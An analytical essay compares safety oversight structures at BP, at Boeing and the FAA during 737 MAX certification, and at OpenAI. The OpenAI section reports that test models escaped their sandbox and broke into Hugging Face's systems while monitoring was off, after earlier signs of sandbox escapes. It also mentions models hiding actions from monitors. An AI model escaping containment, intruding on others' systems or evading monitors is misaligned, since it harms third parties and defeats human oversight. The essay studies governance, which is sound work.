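Four days before the blowout, the engineering team leader arranged to send the rig 15 more centralizers, which hold a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. The manager in charge of the well's operations objected that they were the wrong type and would take about ten hours to install, and the engineering leader gave way. More centralizers might not have prevented the blowout, but the team did not need approval from anyone outside it to leave them out.

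BP had just begun to separate its engineers from operations. The day after the dispute, the operations manager complained to a superior that the new arrangement had made it unclear who could decide what. This complicates the case against embedded engineers, because these engineers already had some formal separation but still deferred to operations, and the reorganization had added confusion at a critical moment.

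### A central function with staff in every operation

BP announced its new Safety and Operational Risk function on September 29, 2010, two days before Bob Dudley became chief executive. According to BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit and Signals Sweeping Changes* (2010), the function would have its own experts inside the operating units, hold all the units to common standards and audit their compliance. It could intervene in any of BP's technical activities. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley.

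This resembles a matrix arrangement. BP had also appointed a safety chief after Texas City, but a spokesman said Bly would have more power because representatives in each business unit could step in when work fell short of BP's standards (Claims Journal, 2010). BP did not explain in its announcement what would happen if a unit's leader disagreed with an intervention, or who would set the representatives' pay.

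BP also replaced its single division for finding and producing oil with three specialized ones, whose heads reported to Dudley, and began a review of its contractors and pay incentives. For the last quarter of 2010, it based all bonuses on safety alone, according to Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011). Such bonuses help prevent explosions only if they reward process safety as well as fewer injuries.

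BP had reason to doubt that a new safety chief would be enough. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency had fined it $87 million for failing to fix problems identified after the Texas City explosion, according to OE Digital's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*.

### What happened after 2010

BP's annual reports show a sharp fall in its most serious leaks and fires during the new function's first few years. A successful safety function would produce such a fall, but BP was also selling many of its operations, including the Texas City refinery in 2013, and a smaller company would have fewer leaks even if its safety had not improved. BP was also spending more on safety while under close attention from courts and regulators, and it counted the leaks itself. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the fall was due to the new reporting line.

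The central safety function did not end fatal process accidents. In September 2022, flammable liquid escaped and caught fire at the BP-operated refinery in Toledo, Ohio, killing two employees. Toledo was one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on the fire listed Texas City among several earlier accidents, and the board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) drew attention to the connection on the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion. By 2022 BP had had central safety staff for over a decade, so the reform was evidently not sufficient. One accident does not show that the central function failed, however, since it may have prevented others.

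### Does structure produce culture?

Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that an organization's culture comes from its structure, and that decentralized structures let production and profit take precedence over safety. People attend to what their bosses measure and reward, and after a few years this becomes the normal way to work. Hopkins therefore thinks that investigators, who often blame culture for an accident, should look first at structure.

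If so, companies waste effort when they try to change how workers feel about safety. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, Hopkins urges oil companies to find and eliminate the warning signs of a catastrophe, with firm leadership from the top. Texas City had focused on its workers instead. In 2004 its staff recorded 48,000 observations of workers' behavior under an expanded safety campaign, which did not typically examine equipment or managers' decisions.

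The decline in completed safety tasks supports Hopkins's argument. BP removed a measure from the bonus formula, and people gave less attention to the work it measured. The evidence from one refinery is limited, because budget cuts would also have left tasks unfinished, but the timing is consistent with his explanation.

The Baker Panel's comparison of refineries is harder for Hopkins to explain. All five had the same parent company and decentralized system, yet the panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington State and a generally good one at Carson in California. It did not find such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Cherry Point and Carson both belonged to another company, ARCO, until 2000 and may have kept habits from that time. Hopkins could reply that decentralization allowed the refineries to remain so different. The panel also found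 complacency about serious risks at all five.

BP's explanations put more weight on the people carrying out the work. Its 2005 report on Texas City stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). But the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, so the explanation has to go beyond the people on duty that day. After the Gulf blowout, BP's internal report gave contractors much of the blame, according to The Independent's *New BP boss Bob Dudley announces major overhaul*. Contractors made serious mistakes at Macondo, and a safety function inside BP has less control over another company's crew. At Texas City, though, BP's own employees ran the startup, and the victims were contractors.

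Cost cutting is a stronger rival explanation. Headquarters ordered the cuts, so local independence did not cause them, and they directly affected maintenance, training and staffing. Much of the damage also predates BP's ownership. Maintenance spending at the refinery fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time. Cost cutting and structure are hard to separate because BP's structure gave the people demanding savings a stronger voice at headquarters than it gave the people responsible for process safety.

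Weak regulation helps to explain why nobody outside BP intervened. From 1995 until the explosion, the federal workplace safety agency carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections of refineries. It also focused on workplaces with high injury rates, which drew attention away from plants like Texas City. But regulation alone cannot explain why Texas City was in such poor condition. In a comparison of 29 Gulf Coast refineries, all under the same federal agency, Texas City's equipment was available for the smallest share of the time in 2004.

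A central safety staff was also not enough at Amoco, where central experts could write rules but did not make the Texas City refinery follow the one on blowdown stacks. Amoco's standards had prohibited new open stacks since 1977 and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major modifications. In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million project that would have removed the stacks, and in 1997 Texas City replaced the blowdown drum with another of the same kind. Investigators found no sign that the refinery had asked permission to depart from Amoco's later specifications, which also called for a flare.

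Centralization can also take knowledge away from a plant. Exxon ran its operations under a single worldwide safety system, but in 1998 an explosion at its subsidiary's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. The company had moved the plant's engineers to its Melbourne office several years earlier, and the official inquiry concluded that operators had lost expert help as a result. BP at least addressed this problem when it decided in 2010 to put central safety staff inside its operations.

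Hopkins accepts that structure cannot do everything. Hopkins told Safety Solutions that safety staff without support from the top are in a hopeless position and might as well quit. A central safety function can bring a warning to the chief executive, but BP's most senior executives chose the cost targets themselves.

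## Boeing: certification work done by the manufacturer's own employees

In the United States, aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, must approve each new design before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to make that finding on its behalf.

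These employees have an unusual kind of embedded authority. Boeing pays and supervises them, much as BP's business units did their engineers, but they are supposed to act for an outside regulator. On the 737 MAX, this duty did not prevent the certification of flawed flight-control software, which played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the results of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, who drew on two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgments are severe, but much of its evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and test records,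 so it is more reliable on what happened than on how to divide the blame.

### From the regulator's appointees to a company unit

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and others independent consultants. Each had a regular contact at the FAA who oversaw the work. A former Boeing engineer told The Seattle Times that these appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

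In 2005 the FAA created a program that authorizes whole companies to do certification work, and it finished implementing the program in 2009. An experienced company such as Boeing could appoint and manage the certifiers itself, with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these certifiers, called authorized representatives. Their questions went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce inquiries to FAA specialists. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned, found that these layers kept representatives from raising concerns freely with the FAA.

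The FAA could still remove a representative, but it seldom did. In one case under the older system, the agency took more than three years to go from doubting an engineer's work to refusing to renew the appointment.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep for itself anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 parts of the 737 MAX's certification (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

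The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There was one engineer for about every 60 authorized representatives. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programs, and some were new engineers with little certification experience.

### How the software gained power

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737, because it thought designing a new aircraft would take too long. The engines had to sit higher and farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. In one required test maneuver, the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as the rules specified.

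Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed and to move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

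The software could do this repeatedly, based on readings from a single sensor. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out near the aircraft's nose, where birds and boarding bridges sometimes damage them. Boeing's earlier version for an Air Force tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot stop it by pulling back on the stick.

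Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unremarkable. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees warned that stressing that the software was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed to this when they asked.

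Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, by name and as a new system. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided some of this information but objected to how Boeing had presented it. The Transportation Department's inspector general likewise found that Boeing's early briefings described MCAS as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not give it close attention.

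### Four seconds or ten

Engineers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the rating affects how much protection the system needs. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should never cause a catastrophe, which usually means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. If Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it would have had a hard time justifying a design that relied on one sensor.

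In 2012 Boeing tested how pilots would respond if the stabilizer moved by itself during a tight turn. One simulator pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic" because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. An engineer then asked whether to rate the failure "hazardous", assuming pilots who knew about the system would react quickly, or "catastrophic", assuming some would not.

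Boeing settled on "hazardous" for this maneuver. In line with FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilots' reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off. The engineer had assumed in asking the question that pilots would know about MCAS, but Boeing later had it removed from their manual.

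Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the document. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result, and no rule specifically required them to.

Boeing's own senior managers also lacked complete information about MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he learned of the ten-second test only while preparing for his interview with committee staff in 2020.

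### Questions that stayed inside the company

In December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause MCAS to malfunction. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS counteracted attempts to adjust the stabilizer. The same engineer reviewed the flight data and recommended investigating.

Colleagues discussed both problems. One wrote that a pilot could fight the software and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" (with the stabilizer badly out of position), but did not think this was a safety issue. Another wrongly believed that MCAS would shut down if its sensor failed. At a meeting on June 22, 2016, participants agreed to a small adjustment and recorded "No real requirement violation". They concluded that other systems would react to a faulty sensor and that MCAS did not need a redesign.

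This is good evidence for one advantage of embedded certifiers. An engineer close to the work noticed the dangerous combination more than two years before the first crash. An outside reviewer who saw only the finished documents could easily have missed it. But the engineer's colleagues were free to settle the question among themselves, and nobody told the FAA.

The meeting's reference to a "requirement violation" helps explain why, since a representative whose job is to confirm compliance may see no reason to report a danger that breaks no rule. But in 2017 a representative knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, and did not tell the FAA, even though the approved design required a working alert. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, and it kept delivering aircraft without a working one.

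### What each FAA office knew

On the morning of March 30, 2016, the leaders of the MAX program approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed to the request worked in the office responsible for pilot training and did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign.

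The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know about the redesign, because it had delegated the relevant work and Boeing had not updated its certification plans. FAA test pilots in a separate office knew because the redesign affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the officials deciding on pilot training and certification, who learned of it only after the first crash. Boeing could therefore say truthfully that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight.

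The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted a revised version of one and delegated approval of that version to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March. None of the 88 papers written on particular technical issues during certification was specifically about MCAS.

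In February 2016, an authorized representative noticed that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed test plans while others gave it almost nothing. The representative wrote to colleagues that "there is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

The inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. In a draft review written after that crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. Stricter enforcement of the same process might therefore have changed little.

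### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely but did not record that they had cut the power. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times. The new crew lost control, and all 189 people aboard died.

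On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other civil aviation authority had done so. Critics also questioned the airlines' maintenance and the pilots' training. Improving either might have saved one or both aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA had approved a system that one broken sensor could trigger repeatedly.

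### Surveys of the certifiers and the regulator

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about "undue pressure", meaning pressure that could interfere with their work for the FAA. More than 520 responded, and 39% said they had perceived it. Of those, 80% had encountered it more than once. The survey also found that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

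Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out to Congress that 97% of survey respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it. The two managers in charge of the MAX program knew about the survey and told committee staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

The 39% figure covers all of Boeing's programs and reflects potential undue pressure as respondents perceived it. Some of the causes they named, such as a heavy workload, can create pressure without a manager applying it. If the unit already had about 1,500 members, only about a third of them responded, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to do so. Still, at least 200 certifiers reported potential undue pressure to their own employer. They also said their dual role, as Boeing's technical experts and the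 FAA's representatives, caused confusion and pressure.

FAA staff had similar complaints about their own agency. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation surveyed all 7,147 people in the FAA's aviation safety organization, and 1,814 responded. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the whole organization, 49% said they did not report safety concerns because they believed nobody would address them.

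The response rate was only 25%, and the staff answered while the FAA was under heavy public criticism for the crashes. Their complaints were mainly about senior leaders and industry influence. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". However, 71% of respondents believed that their immediate manager supported safety.

### The case for delegation

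The FAA delegates certification work because it has too few people to check every part of every aircraft, and because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than an outsider can. Both reasons have become stronger as aircraft have become more complex. Regulators in other countries delegate too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. To do all of that work itself, the FAA would need to hire a large number of engineers, and many of the best candidates would already work for the companies it regulates.

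Delegation has also coincided with a large improvement in safety. The rate of passenger deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, airlines in the United States had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year.

The record is weaker evidence for delegation to company units. Much of the improvement came before the new program took full effect in 2009, and accident rates also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The figures count only American airlines, so they leave out both MAX crashes, even though an American company built the aircraft and the FAA certified them. Two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still citing one death in ten years.

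Delegation at Boeing was also unusually broad. The FAA let the company's unit accept many of its own certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think this was common practice with other manufacturers, though the panel had not examined them all. A regulator could delegate routine checks while keeping approval of new systems that can move an aircraft's controls. The FAA had intended roughly this, but the approach depended on recognizing which systems were new.

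### A weak outside check

The FAA had an absolute veto, because no airline could fly the MAX without its certificate. But it could only refuse certification over dangers it knew about. Boeing's representatives did not supply some of the most important information, and the FAA had too few experienced engineers to find it itself.

When FAA specialists did object, senior FAA managers sometimes overruled them. The House committee found that these managers rejected technical experts' advice about the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. More FAA engineers would not have helped much in these cases, because the experts had already found the problems but lacked the authority to insist on a solution.

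The FAA also had earlier warnings about Boeing's certifiers. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations with the company over problems including falsified certification records at subcontractors. Boeing paid $12 million and could owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company. This rule should not have been necessary, because they were acting on the FAA's behalf.

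In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing the agency's staff objected to a reorganization that they said would cut its engineers' involvement in certification by 60%. They argued that audits after the fact were unlikely to find an unsafe design. The unions had jobs to protect, but the MAX crashes soon lent strong support to their argument.

The crashes did not immediately make the FAA's oversight of Boeing more independent. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the MAX was being recertified. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had misjudged during the original certification. The staff also reported that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

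### Powers withdrawn and returned

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and agreed to put more information about it in the pilots' manuals. In March 2019 the FAA opened an office to make its delegation decisions more consistent, as a 2018 law required. It later accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations on certification and oversight.

The FAA also withdrew some of Boeing's powers. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of manufacturing problems. Each aircraft needs this certificate, which confirms that it is fit to fly, before Boeing can deliver it. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month.

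In September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing employees began doing the final checks in alternating weeks. The FAA found that the two groups were reaching similar results (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It let Boeing resume certifying all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026 (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). By that summer, the FAA had also raised the monthly limit on MAX production from 38 to 47.

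The weekly turns were a sensible test, and better evidence than a promise from Boeing to improve. But Boeing's employees knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so they may have been more careful than they will be once the comparison ends. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argues that inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. That would help, because defects are easier to find before other parts cover them.

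These certificates, however, have little to do with the failure that caused the crashes. The flaw in MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have confirmed that a MAX was built exactly as approved and still have passed a dangerous aircraft. The FAA's comparison tested whether Boeing's employees can judge a finished aircraft as strictly as government inspectors do, not whether an engineer who doubts a new design, as one did in December 2015, would now take that doubt to the FAA.

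## OpenAI: a board committee with a veto and safety teams inside research

OpenAI has a board committee that can stop it from releasing a model, but the staff who test the models and design their safeguards report to executives who also run the company's research. The committee therefore depends largely on the company to learn when it should block a release, much as the FAA depended on Boeing when certifying the 737 MAX.

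### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for a new model, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "leadership" means the chief executive or a person they designate. That person makes the final decision to deploy a model and accepts the remaining risk, but the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

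OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk over the advisory group's objection, whereas a NASA manager needs the technical authorities' agreement first. The main restraint is the board's power to overrule the chief executive, including its Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's and the European Union's AI laws. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers severe harms, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

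If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This requirement is sensible because new tools or further training can undermine the case for a model that has already passed its review, just as a repair can invalidate a submarine's certificate.

OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Before the Challenger launch and during Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers instead expected engineers to prove that there was a danger.

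Power to change the *Frontier Governance Framework* is spread more widely. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executives may propose changes. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI publishes its reasons for these changes within 30 days.

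Lawyers can reasonably maintain a document written to satisfy the law. But under this framework, no single person at OpenAI has a role comparable to that of the engineers in the Navy's SUBSAFE program, who are personally accountable for the technical requirements they own.

### A committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of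 Sony.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain terms. Under these, the committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

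The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information. The other members may also sit on the company's board, so they may review a company they help direct. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

These protections are stronger than those NASA's safety office had before either shuttle accident, but they cover a small group of part-time directors who need other people to run the tests. The director of Naval Reactors has inspectors at every shipyard and reads their reports. OpenAI's committee can demand information from the company's leaders, but its members can't ask for a particular test result unless they know it exists.

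There is no confirmed case of the committee stopping a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the four-person committee could request delays until the company had put safeguards in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public record whether the committee often gets its way in private or never objects.

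### Safety staff move into research

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized the teams below the board. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks from AI. Jan Leike, who had been running it, resigned and accused the company of putting products ahead of safety, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

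Superalignment was a research team and did not approve releases, so closing it did not remove a veto. Leike's complaint about computing power shows that a separate team can still depend on others for resources. OpenAI created a mission alignment team that September to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, then disbanded it in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

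The July 2026 reorganization affected many more of the people who work on releases. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head under Glaese. Stan noted that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years.

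According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by the commentator aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen. If Jain thinks a model needs three more weeks of testing and Glaese disagrees, the next manager up is Chen, the head of research. Jain can presumably still raise the concern with the Safety Advisory Group, but the managers who influence Jain's career are also responsible for producing new models.

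This arrangement falls between the usual types. OpenAI still has a head of safety with specialist teams, rather than safety staff spread among product groups. But those staff lack the separate boss outside research that a matrix arrangement would give them. The closest earlier case is NASA's Marshall center in 1986, where the safety staff also worked for the directorate whose leaders they might have had to oppose.

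Several senior safety people left at about the same time. Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had also left OpenAI by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Of these departures, Agarwal's may matter most for the approval process. In 2025 a company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that she was leading the Safety Advisory Group and making "all of the evaluation calls" about necessary safeguards.

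A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a real problem with moving authority often. People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures do not show that OpenAI's decisions became worse. But the researchers who modeled NASA's independent authority thought its ability to recruit respected engineers would be one of the best signs of its health.

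### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shut the team down at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described this as streamlining before a public share sale. Constantin, writing about the report, said that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

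"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

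The two accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, but both describe specialists who are responsible for separate risks and report to Jain. A clear advantage of this arrangement is that someone who asks who is responsible for biological risk can expect to get a name.

It is less clear who considers the risks together. Suppose a model is slightly better than its predecessor at finding security flaws, at biology and at hiding its actions from monitors. Each specialist might reasonably accept the change in their own area, even if the three changes together justified a delay. A single head of preparedness could have been responsible for noticing this. Now it falls to Jain or the Safety Advisory Group. The May framework lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but OpenAI named nobody in that post in its reply about the team.

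### The case for putting safety inside research

In a memo obtained by WIRED, Chen cited the pace of work as the reason for the merger. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," Chen wrote, adding that the time between releases had fallen greatly. A separate safety department that waits for a finished model could delay releases, or end up approving models it has barely had time to study.

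Much of a model's behavior depends on choices made in training, such as which actions to reward, and this strengthens the case for placing safety researchers on the training team. A researcher there can object to a bad reward before the model has learned from it, while someone who inspects the finished model can only report the result and may have to ask for weeks of retraining.

Some safeguards also use resources that only research leaders can provide. OpenAI's newer monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. An executive who runs both research and safety can order researchers to provide that extra computing power, whereas a separate safety chief would have to negotiate for it. Finally, a dangerous model can do harm during testing, long before anyone asks for approval to release it.

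Naval Reactors offers some support for this view, since it also makes safety part of its engineers' ordinary work. But that office stays responsible for its reactors until disposal, so it would probably have to deal with any problems caused by a rushed approval. A research executive whose success depends on the next model has less reason to wait. The merger also doesn't by itself make a safety researcher's pay independent of a launch date.

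### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). A veto over releases alone could not have prevented this, because nobody had asked to release the prototype. The board committee can also require safeguards, and that power could have helped if its members had known enough to use it.

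OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the prototype. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in concluded that the safeguards it uses on released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company had switched off some protections to measure how well the models could hack.

This was an important safety decision, although it was not made at a launch meeting. Anyone who can exempt a test from monitoring can in effect grant a waiver. OpenAI has since made the more expensive monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A research team can no longer skip it on the grounds that such a model seems harmless.

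Other consequences made authority more centralized. OpenAI restricted its research systems, which slowed research somewhat, and regularly briefed the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. It deactivated the prototype and planned to centralize incident response. A company can reasonably centralize this authority while leaving safety researchers inside the research organization, because stopping an attack and shaping a model's training require different kinds of access.

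The break-in also exposed a dispute about the company's thresholds. A critic told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of the *Preparedness Framework*, the models had already reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not answer directly and pointed to its continuing review. The Critical level requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", a phrase open to interpretation. Whoever interprets it can decide whether the stricter rules apply, much as a NASA manager could decide that foam strikes were a maintenance problem.

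### What the merger can and cannot explain

The break-in and the merger both became public in July, but the merger cannot explain OpenAI's security failures unless it took effect well before WIRED reported it on July 10. OpenAI began handling the break-in as a security incident on July 5. It had also missed warning signs weeks before the break-in, when its models were already exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The reported end of the Preparedness team came even later than the merger.

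The timing does not rule out the practice of putting safety under a research leader as a contributing cause, because OpenAI had done so before. Researchers who expect a model to do well at its task may be slower to imagine it attacking another company. But a separate office could also have underestimated the prototype. Blaming the reporting lines would require knowing who saw the early warnings, what they recommended and who decided to continue.

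There is, however, some evidence that the merger helped afterward. Glaese, who was now responsible for both research and safety, publicly defended the resulting slowdown and said in August that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal."

### Two pauses and a withheld model

On August 7, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model, and was pausing some of the work. Eleven days later, the company said it had stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A significant amount of research on Astra and on hacking also had to wait for tougher security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

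OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for concern. The company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, and planned to involve outside organizations. The old text needed work, as the dispute over "all severity levels" shows. But rewriting thresholds just as a model reaches them gives a company an opportunity to loosen them, so outsiders will want to compare the two versions line by line.

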